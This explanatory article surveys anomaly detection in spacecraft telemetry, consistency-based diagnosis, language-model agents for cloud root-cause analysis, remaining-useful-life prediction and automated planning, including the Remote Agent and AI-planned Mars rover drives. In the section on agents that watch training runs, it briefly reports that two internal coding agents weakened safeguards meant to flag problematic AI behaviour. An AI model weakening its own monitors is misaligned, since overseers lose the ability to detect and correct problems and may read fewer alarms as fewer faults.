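Writing a model by hand for thousands of telemetry channels is impractical, so learned detectors build one from past telemetry, most of it healthy. They score each new stretch of data by how unusual it is and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Because they learn what is normal from past data, they may miss faults that were already present in it, and may raise false alarms when the satellite performs a harmless manoeuvre for the first time.

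NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published Telemanom, an influential detector of this type, in 2018. A neural network forecasts each channel from its recent history, and the difference between the forecast and the actual reading is the residual. Telemanom adjusts each channel's threshold to its recent errors, then discards the weaker alarms in a step called pruning. NASA also released labelled telemetry from the Curiosity rover (MSL) and the SMAP satellite, and researchers have tested new detectors on these two datasets ever since.

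Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, argued that the public datasets used to test anomaly detectors had created an illusion of progress, because many of their anomalies were so obvious that one line of code could find them. In about half of NASA's examples, the reading changed by many orders of magnitude. In others, a varying signal suddenly became constant, which a check for identical consecutive readings could detect. They thought perhaps 10% of the NASA examples were mildly challenging. They also solved 316 of 367 series published by Yahoo (86.1%) with one-line formulas, about as well as most papers that used complex methods.

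For the Yahoo result, Wu and Keogh chose the numbers in each formula separately for each series, using those that best separated the known anomalies from the rest. This shows that the anomalies were easy to separate, but an engineer with new telemetry could not choose the numbers this way without already knowing which points were anomalies. Wu and Keogh acknowledge that the numbers would normally have to come from training data, and they don't present their one-liners as useful detectors. *Position* (2024) provides better evidence for their case by showing that simple baselines outperformed the leading deep-learning models on both NASA datasets.

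Wu and Keogh found other flaws. Some labels were plainly wrong. In one Yahoo series, the labels marked one dropout as an anomaly but not another that was almost identical. Many series were normal until a failure at the end, so a program could score well by guessing that the last readings were anomalous. Anomalies were also far too common. In three of NASA's series, a single continuous anomaly took up more than half the test data.

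This last flaw matters because of the base-rate problem. The detector from the fleet example, which catches 99% of anomalies and has a 1% false-alarm rate, would do very differently depending on the data:

| Data | Share that is anomalous | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|
| NASA SMAP test data | 13.13% | 94% |
| European Space Agency, Mission 1 | 1.80% | 64% |
| European Space Agency, Mission 2 | 0.58% | 37% |
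| The imaginary fleet | 0.01% | 1% |

Scoring methods have also made detectors look better than they are. Under a common convention called point adjustment, a detector that flags any moment of an anomaly gets credit for the whole of it. A program that raises alarms at random in 5% of all seconds therefore has a 99.4% chance of getting full credit for a 100-second anomaly. *PaAno* (2026) drops point adjustment and uses a newer benchmark, TSB-AD, whose creators corrected the labels. It also adds measures that do not depend on any one alarm threshold. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, although an operator still has to pick a threshold.

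*Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) agrees with the criticism that most popular datasets are unsuitable, but suggests that having normal data first and failure later may be intrinsic to the task, since machines are more likely to run well and then break than the reverse. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) points out that each series in the UCR archive, Wu and Keogh's own replacement, has only one variable. Spacecraft faults, however, often show up in the relation between several variables. Wu and Keogh also think that a test series should ideally contain exactly one anomaly, so that the detector only has to locate it. This makes scoring simple but doesn't measure false alarms on healthy data, which they say researchers should evaluate separately.

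*Fortifying Time Series* (2026) still tests on the old SMAP and MSL datasets. Like *Position*, it describes SMAP as telemetry from a Mars rover, but SMAP is a satellite that measures soil moisture from Earth orbit. The mistake does not change any scores, but it suggests that people can work with these datasets for years without looking closely at the machines that produced them.

### The European Space Agency's benchmark

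Kotowski and colleagues designed their benchmark largely to answer these criticisms. It contains 17.5 years of telemetry from two real missions, with anomalies scattered through long healthy periods. Engineers labelled 844 events and made several rounds of corrections. Kotowski's team left out a third mission partly because its anomalies were trivial by Wu and Keogh's definition.

Many of the labelled events are not faults. In the second mission, 613 of 644 are what the benchmark calls rare nominal events, such as planned manoeuvres, resets and calibrations. A reset is an anomaly only if the ground did not command it, so a detector that uses only sensor readings cannot always tell a fault from a planned event. The dataset therefore includes more than 3.5 million commands, but it hides the names of commands and channels for confidentiality, which rules out models based on the physics of the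 spacecraft.

Two scores matter most to operators. *Recall* is the share of real events that the detector finds, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that match real events. The results below count rare nominal events as things to detect, because none of the detectors could separate them from anomalies.

| Test | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1, six channels | Telemanom, adapted | 0.148 | 0.894 |
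| Mission 1, six channels | Telemanom, adapted and pruned | 0.999 | 0.424 |
| Mission 1, all channels | Telemanom, adapted and pruned | 0.050 | 0.870 |
| Mission 1, all channels | Isolation forest | below 0.001 | 0.967 |
| Mission 2, all channels | Limit at five standard deviations | 0.203 | 0.972 |

On six channels, pruning removed nearly all the false alarms but also more than half of the correct detections. On the full set of channels, even the pruned version was wrong roughly 19 times out of 20. Isolation forest, which looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest, found almost every event in the first mission but raised far more false alarms than correct ones. In the second mission, a simple statistical limit, close to the method that control rooms already use, had the best overall score on the full set. No detector accurately distinguished the nine actual anomalies in that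 mission's test data from the many planned events.

These figures are a starting point, since Kotowski and colleagues mostly used default settings and invited others to improve on the results. They also found that much of Telemanom's advantage came from how it set thresholds and merged neighbouring alarms. Some detectors with poor scores might therefore improve a lot with better processing of the same output, a step that threshold-free comparisons leave out.

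More recent work has moved towards putting detectors on the satellite. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) uses the European benchmark to develop detectors for small on-board computers, which could raise an alarm without waiting for a ground station. Di and colleagues report that SpaceHMchat, which works on the ground, successfully started detection programs more than 99% of the time. This figure measures whether the language model called the tools correctly, and a correctly called detector can still miss the fault.

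### AI agents that watch training runs

AI companies now use language-model agents to monitor training runs, the expensive process in which a model learns from data on many chips. A run can last for weeks, and a hardware fault or a bad setting can waste much of that time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, compared with 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs and serves finished models.

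EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) explains that the 79% covers 1 August to 18 October and counts only success without human intervention. OpenAI's researchers chose which assignments to give to agents. The company's September report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), used another AI system to judge success and left out cases with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison of success rates over time and warned that changes in what researchers delegate could affect that comparison.

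The figure is evidence that agents already do a good deal of this work unaided on real runs, but it measures neither recall nor precision. An agent could complete four in five monitoring assignments and still miss most of the rare, expensive faults, or it could catch all of those faults and fail at something else.

Using agents as monitors also raises the question of who checks the agents. OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. A weakened detector raises fewer alarms, which an observer could mistake for fewer problems.

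### When the detector itself stops

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stalled at 2:14 p.m. It was processing an alarm when two parts of the program tried to change the same data at once. The software gave no sign that it had stopped, so the operators, who relied on it to report lost power lines, took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

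New events piled up behind the stalled one. At 2:41 the server that ran the alarm software failed. A backup took over with the same backlog and failed 13 minutes later. An automatic message alerted the computing staff, who restarted the server. The restart did not restore the alarms, and the staff did not check with the operators that the alarms were working.

Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring companies phoned the operators about strange readings, but the operators' own system showed no alarms, and the operators were slow to believe that the problem was on their own grid. Soon after 4:00, the failures spread across the region, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

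A second detector might have caught the problem. The organisation that coordinated the regional grid had software that estimated the state of the network every few minutes and checked it for dangerous contingencies. Around midday, an analyst had switched off its automatic runs to correct an error, then forgotten to switch them back on. The software did not work properly again until minutes before the blackout.

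The usual protection against this kind of silence is a *heartbeat*, a regular message confirming that the detector is working. The part that does the detecting has to send it. FirstEnergy's server kept running for almost half an hour after its alarms had stopped, so a heartbeat from the server would have looked normal. For the satellite's power line, engineers could also test the whole path from reading to alarm. Once a day, the software would subtract 0.2 volt from a copy of sensor A's readings and feed the result to a copy of the cumulative sum. If no test alarm reached the operator's screen within about half a minute, someone would need to find out why.

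## Finding the cause and predicting the next failure

Suppose the detector on sensor A raises an alarm because A's readings are low. The operator cannot tell from the alarm whether regulator R has let the voltage drop or A is wrong. Switching to a backup regulator will not fix a bad sensor, but if the drop is real, ignoring A leaves the instruments short of voltage. The obvious next step is to check sensor B.

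### Conflicts and the smallest explanations

*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) set out how software can do this reasoning for any system, given a description of the system's design. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) described a working program that did it for electronic circuits. Engineers call the method *consistency-based diagnosis*. It needs a description of how each part behaves when working correctly, but no list of the ways a part can fail.

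The software first looks for *conflicts*, which are sets of parts that cannot all be healthy given the readings. Suppose A reads low and B reads normal. If R and A were both healthy, the line would be at 28.0 volts and A would show it, so {R, A} is a conflict. A and B measure the same line and disagree, so {A, B} is another. R and B do not conflict, because B would read normal if both it and the regulator were healthy.

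A *diagnosis* is a set of parts whose being faulty would explain the readings. Reiter adds that it must contain no part it could do without, and proves that the diagnoses are exactly the sets that include at least one part from every conflict and have none to spare. A belongs to both conflicts, so A alone is a diagnosis. R covers only the first conflict and B only the second, so R and B together are the other diagnosis. In that case the line really has dropped, and B is reading high by just enough to hide it. The same steps give the diagnoses for the other combinations:

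| Readings | Conflicts | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| A low, B normal | {R, A} and {A, B} | A alone, or R and B together |
| A normal, B low | {R, B} and {A, B} | B alone, or R and A together |
| Both low | {R, A} and {R, B} | R alone, or A and B together |

The method assumes the readings are correct. If the detector wrongly classified A's readings as low, the conflicts are also false, and the software will identify a healthy part as faulty.

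Each added part doubles the number of possible combinations of healthy and faulty parts, so three parts have eight combinations and thirty have more than a billion. De Kleer and Williams's method therefore stores only the smallest conflicts and diagnoses, and in practice computes only the more probable ones. NASA's Remote Agent, which briefly controlled a space probe in 1999, used this kind of diagnosis.

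### Ranking the explanations

When both sensors read low, the logic alone cannot choose between a faulty regulator and two faulty sensors. De Kleer and Williams rank the diagnoses by probability. For each one, they multiply the chances that the blamed parts are faulty by the chances that all the others are healthy. If each part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, the results are:

R alone: 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.001

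A and B together: 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.000001

The odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the single fault. By the same calculation, when only A reads low, a fault in A alone is more likely than faults in both R and B.

This assumes that the parts fail independently, so the shared reference circuit from the fault tree changes the ranking too. A fault there that makes both sensors read low, with the same 1 in 10,000 chance as before, is 100 times more likely than two separate sensor faults. The odds that the regulator is the cause fall from 1,000 to 1 to about 10 to 1. An operator who switched to the backup regulator every time both sensors read low would be wrong about once in 11 times rather than once in 1,000.

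Engineers can fix this by adding the reference circuit to the model as a fourth part, so that the software lists it as a diagnosis on its own. But someone has to know that the circuit is shared and estimate how often it fails. De Kleer and Williams say that their method could handle dependent faults but would need "voluminous data" to do so. A satellite operator may lack that data because it may never have seen this circuit fail.

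### Choosing the next measurement

Another measurement can often settle the matter. De Kleer and Williams' program picks the one that it expects to leave the least uncertainty, as measured by the entropy H:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each remaining diagnosis, and the sum runs over all of them. H is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The best measurements tend to split the likely diagnoses evenly. On the power line, a third sensor with its own reference circuit would help distinguish a faulty regulator from a faulty shared circuit, while another reading from A would not.

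De Kleer and Williams work through a small circuit in which three multipliers feed two adders, and each component has a 1% chance of being faulty. Both outputs should be 12, but the first is 10 and the second is 12. The most likely faults are in the first multiplier and the first adder, at 48% each. The program measures the wire between them and finds the multiplier's output correct, which raises the probability that the first adder is faulty to 94%.

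The adder is fine. De Kleer and Williams had put faults in the second multiplier and the second adder, and the two errors cancelled out at the second output. Two more measurements reveal this and raise the probability of the correct pair to 97%. They suggest stopping when a diagnosis reaches a threshold such as 90%, but in this case, which they call unusual, the program would have stopped at the wrong part. They suggest a higher threshold if a mistake would have serious consequences.

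Their method also assumes that a part's behaviour does not change over time, so it does not cover intermittent faults. A loose connector that fails only when the satellite is cold could produce readings that no single diagnosis seems to explain.

### How agents diagnose cloud services

A large cloud service consists of many small programs, called microservices, that send requests to one another. Engineers change them constantly, so a complete description of healthy behaviour would soon be out of date. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) write in *EviRCA* that older diagnosis algorithms for these services can be accurate but depend on a map of the system, carefully prepared training data or a model built for that system.

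Language-model agents can start with less preparation. They work from three kinds of telemetry. Metrics are numbers recorded over time, such as processor use. Logs are messages that programs write about what they are doing, and attackers can sometimes plant text in them. Traces record how a request passed from one program to the next and how long each step took. The agent searches this data by running a query or writing a short program, uses the result to decide what to check next, and continues until it names a cause. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that slows down after a routine update. The agent would look up recent changes, then run a few queries chosen to distinguish the possible causes.

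Wang and colleagues describe how a model diagnosed a failure in a telecom system. The failure occurred between 4:00 and 4:30, and six components looked abnormal. Two databases had brief spikes in connections soon after 4:00, two containers (isolated packages that each run a program) were slow, and two of the machines that host containers had high processor use. A measure of the service's overall health worsened only at 4:19, so the model ruled out the database spikes as too early. One container was responding 3.9 times slower than normal. A second container on the same machine was healthy, which made a fault in the whole machine unlikely, since that should have affected both containers. The model correctly diagnosed a processor fault in the slow container.

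### Scores on OpenRCA

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), a widely used test of this skill, describes 335 failures from three business systems (a bank, a telecom company and an online market), with 68 gigabytes of telemetry. Each question covers a half-hour window, and the agent must identify one or more of the faulty component, the reason and the time the fault began. The agent chooses components and reasons from fixed lists, and the time it gives must be accurate to within a minute. An answer counts as correct only if every requested item is right and the agent names the right number of faults.

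| Set-up | Model | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| RCA-Agent, January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.3% |
| RCA-Agent, September 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13.1% |
| EviRCA, September 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% |

RCA-Agent, which came with the benchmark, writes its own code to search the raw telemetry. Giving it a much newer model barely improved its score. EviRCA, built by Wang and colleagues, first uses ordinary software to reduce the half-hour of telemetry to a short set of cards. Each card describes one abnormal component, when the trouble started and the possible reasons. The language model reads the cards and can look up more detail, but it never handles the raw data. With the same model, EviRCA scored more than three times as high as RCA-Agent and used 15 to 26 times fewer tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes).

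Better models probably help too. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%. But Wang and colleagues found that when either of their two models failed a case, the other also failed it at least 81% of the time. They also found that the cards left out the faulty component in only 22.5% of EviRCA's failures on single-fault cases. The most common error, at 35%, was to identify as the cause a downstream component with more dramatic symptoms than the faulty one.

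General advice about how to investigate can make an agent worse at finding the cause of a fault. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, gave GPT-5.2 a five-step procedure that included a rule to prefer the earliest anomaly. On one part of the market data, the agent solved 11 of 78 cases with the full procedure and 19 without this rule. They suspect that the first readings in a window are often still abnormal because of the previous fault, and that the agent mistook these for signs of the new one. They ran the comparison once and did not test the difference for statistical significance.

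Knowledge of the particular system helped more. Gopal and Krishnan gave a model the failures from one half of the market system, along with the correct answers, and had it write rules for recognising each type of fault. These rules raised the number of solved cases on the other half from 11 to 28. The gain was statistically significant in their tests, but the two halves have the same layout and types of fault. A company could write similar rules from its own past incidents, though they might not work on a different service.

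Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) also found in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* that changing the prompt alone did not remove the main types of failure. Having the cooperating agents share more information with each other reduced communication failures by up to 15 percentage points.

Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) warn in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* that a good overall score can hide large differences between systems. EviRCA's best overall result combines 62.7% on the telecom system with 29.7% on the market system, where many windows contain more than one fault and the cards often miss network faults. OpenRCA also gives every agent the correct half-hour to search, and EviRCA is told how many faults to find, but an on-call engineer usually has neither piece of information.

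### Live systems and extra suspects

Microsoft's AIOpsLab tests agents on running copies of cloud applications. It injects a fault, and the agent must detect, locate, explain or repair it. Because the applications are running, the agent can try something and see what changes, which it couldn't do with recorded telemetry.

IBM's ITBench covers a wider range of IT work. *ITBench-AA* (2026), a version that the company Artificial Analysis worked on with IBM, tests diagnosis from recorded snapshots. It includes 59 incidents on Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. In one, users cannot reach a website's front end because a network rule blocks its traffic.

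An agent scores zero if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of its listed causes that are true. An agent that lists only the network rule scores 100%. If it also lists the front end, which was affected by the fault but didn't cause it, it scores 50%. If it lists only the front end, it scores zero.

Claude Opus 4.7 led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* with 47% when the test launched in May 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol now leads with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. Longer investigations have not produced better answers. In the May results, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per incident and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Agents that investigated longer tended to add symptoms to their list of causes.

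Agents score much higher on some other tests. GPT-6 Astra passed every task on *RCA Bench*, which was made by Edge Delta, a company that sells monitoring software. The same model is not among the top three on ITBench-AA, so it scores no more than 52.5% there. A company choosing an agent would learn more from testing it on the company's own past incidents than from either score.

### Correct answers without the evidence

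An agent can also name the right cause without establishing why it is right. OpenRCA's telecom system has only five possible reasons, so an agent that guesses will be right one time in five when it only has to identify the reason. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenRCA 2.0* that existing datasets label the root cause but not the path from it to the symptoms. Their version reconstructs that path from faults that the testers injected themselves. *DataTrace* (2026), which takes a similar approach to data systems, reports that OpenRCA 2.0 found many correct identifications were not grounded in the evidence.

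*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) examines three investigations in which the agent named both the right component and the right cause, yet scored zero on evidence collection. An operator who has to approve a repair can't tell a lucky answer from a well-supported one without asking for the reasoning, and even then an agent that guessed may give a convincing explanation.

### Faults in a satellite's power system

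Di and colleagues trained the language model in SpaceHMchat, a satellite assistant, to diagnose faults from examples. They converted past telemetry into questions and answers, each pairing a stretch of readings with the name of the fault. The model has 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Di and colleagues report that it diagnosed more than 85,000 test samples with 89.43% accuracy, taking an average of 49 seconds per diagnosis. The same model did poorly without this training.

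At that accuracy, about 9,000 answers were wrong. The accuracy was also measured on a ground copy of one power system, with faults that the researchers chose and injected. The prompt lists the possible fault types, so the model may assign a new kind of fault to one of the listed types. Consistency-based diagnosis avoids this problem because it can identify a faulty part without knowing how the part failed.

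In one example, the satellite is in the Earth's shadow and three battery packs should be sharing the load. Packs 3 and 4 supply about 0.34 and 0.35 ampere, but the reading for pack 2 is zero. The model correctly concludes that pack 2 has an open circuit, a break that stops current from flowing. But its printed explanation does not rule out a failed current sensor, which would also read zero while the pack worked normally. An engineer could check whether the currents from the other two packs had each risen by about half, as they should if pack 2 had really dropped out and the load had stayed the same.

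Once SpaceHMchat has identified a fault, it searches manuals and old reports for possible causes. For an open circuit in one of the satellite's loads, it suggested a loose connector or radiation damage, among other causes. These searches took just over two minutes, and Di and colleagues estimate that a person would need more than 30 minutes. SpaceHMchat gave 965 references across 50 test tasks, and 939 of them led to a document that the reader could open. Di and colleagues judged all 50 answers helpful, but this doesn't show that the suggested causes were right.

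### How long a part has left

Software can also try to predict failures. Engineers call the time until a part needs replacing its *remaining useful life*. For example, a remote ground station might run on solar panels by day and a battery by night. Suppose the battery now holds 90% of its original capacity, and operators must replace it at 80%. If it loses 0.5 percentage points a month, its remaining useful life is (90 − 80) / 0.5 = 20 months.

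But the rate is uncertain. If it is between 0.4 and 0.7 points a month, the battery could last from 14 to 25 months. An error in measuring today's capacity widens the range further. If the true capacity is between 89% and 91%, the battery could last from 13 months to more than 27.

The early end of the range matters most for planning. If a new battery takes six months to arrive, an operator who relies on the 20-month estimate will order it in month 14. But if the battery wears out at the fastest rate, it will reach its limit that same month, and the station will spend six months with a battery that is too weak. Ordering in month 8 avoids this, though the operator may then replace a battery that had almost a year left.

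These calculations assume the battery wears out at a steady rate, but lithium batteries often fade slowly at first and then much faster. If this battery's rate of loss doubled to one point a month at 85%, it would last 15 months instead of 20, and its early readings might not show the change coming. Software can reduce this uncertainty by using a physical model of wear or by learning from other batteries that have already worn out.

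The second approach can work well in the laboratory. In 2019, Kristen Severson, Peter Attia and colleagues reported charging and discharging 124 lithium-ion cells until they wore out. Their best model used data from only the first 100 cycles to predict how many cycles a cell would last, with an average error of about 9%. But the researchers tested only one commercial type of cell and kept the cells in temperature-controlled chambers.

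A battery in service goes through hot and cold seasons, partial charges and changing loads. Even its present capacity is hard to measure, because the most direct method is to discharge it completely, which would leave the station without power. Maintenance crews also try to replace parts before they fail, so nobody finds out when those parts would have failed or whether the predictions were right.

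This makes it hard to say how accurate these predictions are outside the laboratory. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found in 2022 that the military services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance. The services could give examples of breakdowns they had avoided but did not consistently track the results. For spacecraft, even test data are scarce. The longest forecasting record in Di and colleagues' dataset covers 94 orbits, or about six days in low Earth orbit. A battery losing 0.5 points a month would lose only about 0.1 point in that time.

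How long the battery lasts also depends on the operator's choices. If the ground station switched off one of its antennas at night, the battery might lose 0.4 points a month instead of 0.7 and last 25 months instead of 14. A forecast is therefore more useful if it gives a separate estimate for each plan the operator is considering.

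## Generating plans and checking them

Suppose the software has diagnosed regulator R as faulty, and the satellite carries a spare. The software must now plan how to move the power line to the spare, and the order of the steps matters. If it connects the spare too early, two regulators will drive the same line at slightly different voltages. The instruments will lose power while operating if it disconnects R too early.

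### States, actions and goals

*Automated planning* searches for a sequence of actions that turns the present situation into a desired one. The planner starts from a *state*, a list of the facts that hold now. Here, R is connected, the spare is disconnected and the instruments are on. The *goal* is a list of facts that should hold at the end. In this case, the spare should be connected, R disconnected and the instruments on again. Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before the software may take it, and *effects*, the changes it makes to the state.

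| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Switch instruments off | Instruments are on | Instruments are off |
| Disconnect R | R is connected, instruments are off | R is disconnected |
| Connect spare | R and the spare are disconnected | Spare is connected |
| Switch instruments on | Instruments are off, a regulator is connected | Instruments are on |

At the start, the planner can only switch the instruments off. Switching them back on would restore the starting state, so it disconnects R instead. It then connects the spare and switches the instruments on, completing a four-step plan.

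As with diagnoses, each added yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, so forty facts allow more than a trillion. Planners therefore estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore the most promising ones first. One common estimate is the number of steps a plan would need if no action undid the effect of another.

Checking a finished plan is much easier than finding one. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when it is carried out and the final state meets the goal, so a checker only has to go through the steps once. For a 200-step plan, that means checking 200 actions and the final state, whereas a planner with three choices at each step has about 10^95 possible plans of that length to choose from.

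### A branch for every surprise

The four-step plan assumes that every step works, but the relay that disconnects R might stick, or the spare might be dead. A plan can include a branch for each outcome. With two outcomes per step, four steps have 16 possible endings, ten steps have 1,024, and twenty have more than a million. Planners can merge branches that reach the same state and leave out very unlikely ones, but somebody still has to think beforehand of each way a step could go wrong.

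The usual alternative is *replanning*. The software makes one plan for the expected course of events and, after each step, compares the telemetry with the expected effect. When they differ, it plans again from the system's actual state, so one unexpected result in a ten-step plan requires one extra round of planning.

The weakness of replanning is that the software accounts for a surprise only after it has happened. If the spare is dead, the software will detect this only after it has disconnected R. It can recover if the relay lets it reconnect R, but not if the disconnection is permanent. A sensible design includes branches for the few steps that can't be undone and leaves the rest to replanning. Here, that would mean testing the spare before disconnecting R. The machine also needs something safe to do while the planner works.

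### The Remote Agent in space

In May 1999, NASA's Remote Agent software took control of Deep Space 1, a probe built to test new technology. The software's planner turned mission goals into a timeline of activities, such as firing the engine or photographing asteroids. Another component, the executive, broke each activity into detailed commands and sent them. A diagnosis engine called Livingstone found faults by the consistency-based method and could suggest a way to restore a lost function. If the executive could not complete a plan, it put the probe into a standby state and requested a new plan from the planner.

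Engineers tested the software by feeding it readings that imitated faults. In one test, a camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on, and the planner made a new plan in which the camera stayed on. The software also reset an electronics unit that had stopped responding, ignored a sensor that gave false readings, and, when a thruster stuck shut, switched to a control mode that did not need it.

On 18 May, a day into the experiment, a fault in the Remote Agent's own software kept it from shutting down the ion engine when the plan required it. Two parts of the executive were each waiting for the other, a condition called a deadlock. The ground team stopped the experiment, ran a shorter version on 21 May, and met all of its objectives.

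The deadlock depended on a rare coincidence of timing that had never occurred on the ground, despite thousands of opportunities. Before the flight, NASA researchers had used a *model checker*, a program that systematically works through the possible orders of events, to find a very similar error in another part of the executive. After the flight, a team that did not know the cause found the deadlock with the same technique. Checking the plan would not have found it, because the plan was valid and the error was in the program that carried it out.

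### Can language models plan?

The Remote Agent's engineers had to write its models of the probe by hand in a formal language. A language model can start from an ordinary written description, which saves a lot of work if its plans are good.

In 2024 many planning researchers thought language models could not plan on their own. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposed having a model guess at a plan, testing it with outside checkers, and having the model try again using their feedback. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) then tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. o1 was a clear improvement, but it failed on harder problems and usually produced an incoherent plan when no plan was possible. That paper also recommended adding a checker.

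Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, overturned much of the earlier view of how well language models plan. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and directing rovers. The language models had to write complete plans without tools, while the conventional planners had half an hour per task. A program called VAL checked every plan from the language models. In a second round, the researchers replaced meaningful names with random strings, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

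| Planner | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains behind the random names, so memory may have helped it there. On the other four, which it never recognised, it lost only seven tasks. Language models can now produce valid plans, some of them more than 200 steps long.

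The language models' performance varied by domain, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in a domain about tightening nuts, where the conventional planner Scorpion Maidu solved 30. It solved only 16 of the 45 rover tasks, where LAMA, another conventional planner, solved 34. The conventional planners typically needed only seconds on one processor core, and the language models used orders of magnitude more energy.

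Corrêa and colleagues could count the correct plans only because VAL rejected the invalid ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 tasks, and an operator without a checker could not easily tell a flawed plan from a sound one. The main reason to use a checker now is that a model can't guarantee a correct plan, even if its average score improves.

Adding a formal planner may help little on easier problems. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) has a language model translate the task into PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, for a conventional planner to solve. With GPT-5.4, this method scored 100% on three of four sets of tasks and over 90% on the fourth, far above the model alone. But Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% with or without it. The tasks come from PlanBench, whose block-stacking problems have at most five blocks, while those of Corrêa and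 colleagues have up to 477.

LLM agents can also do worse when they act one step at a time than when they write the whole plan first. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four older models, including GPT-4o, on 50 tasks. The best set-up that wrote the whole plan first solved 78% of the solvable tasks, while the best agent that acted step by step solved only 40%. The environment did not cause this gap, since the agents could have written a full plan and then followed it. They checked the current state before only 7% of their actions, and most failed runs ended with an action whose preconditions did not hold. Adding a second copy of the model as a critic did not help, because it read the same history and could not check the state itself.

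Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, and the models recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts. That matters for fault management, where the right answer is sometimes that no safe plan exists. GPT-4o's percentages are weak evidence about current models, and Corrêa and colleagues scored the newer ones only on finding valid plans, so it is unclear whether they still have this weakness. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest having a validator stop every illegal action before the agent carries it out. This takes little work where the rules are already written down.

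### Two drives on Mars

Nobody has a complete set of rules for driving over sand and rock. The Perseverance rover's drivers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) normally study the terrain and lay out a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Anthropic's language model Claude.

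According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude worked from high-resolution orbital images of Mars and slope data. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then drew a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, reviewed and revised it, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

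JPL's description of the route as made without input from human route planners applies only to the draft. Anthropic reports that engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Ground-level photographs, which Claude did not have, showed more clearly where sand ripples bordered a narrow passage, and the drivers divided the route more finely there. Sand is a serious hazard on Mars, where the rover Spirit became permanently stuck in it in 2009.

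The engineers also ran the commands through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. This tested whether the commands would work with the flight software, where the rover would end up, and what hazards it might meet on the way.

Perseverance still chose its own path between waypoints. Its AutoNav system used the rover's view of the ground to compare possible paths and steer around obstacles. AutoNav needs waypoints because it cannot see far ahead.

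Engineers estimate that using Claude this way could halve the time they spend planning routes. Two successful drives show that Claude can plan workable routes when people and a simulator check them, but the drives do not establish an error rate. Neither JPL nor Anthropic compares Claude's routes with routes human drivers drew for the same ground.

### Plans for a commander

Military planners call each candidate plan they present to a commander a *course of action*. In the US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software teams spend about two weeks building planning tools with the officers who will use them, then compare the tools' results with those of crews working unaided.

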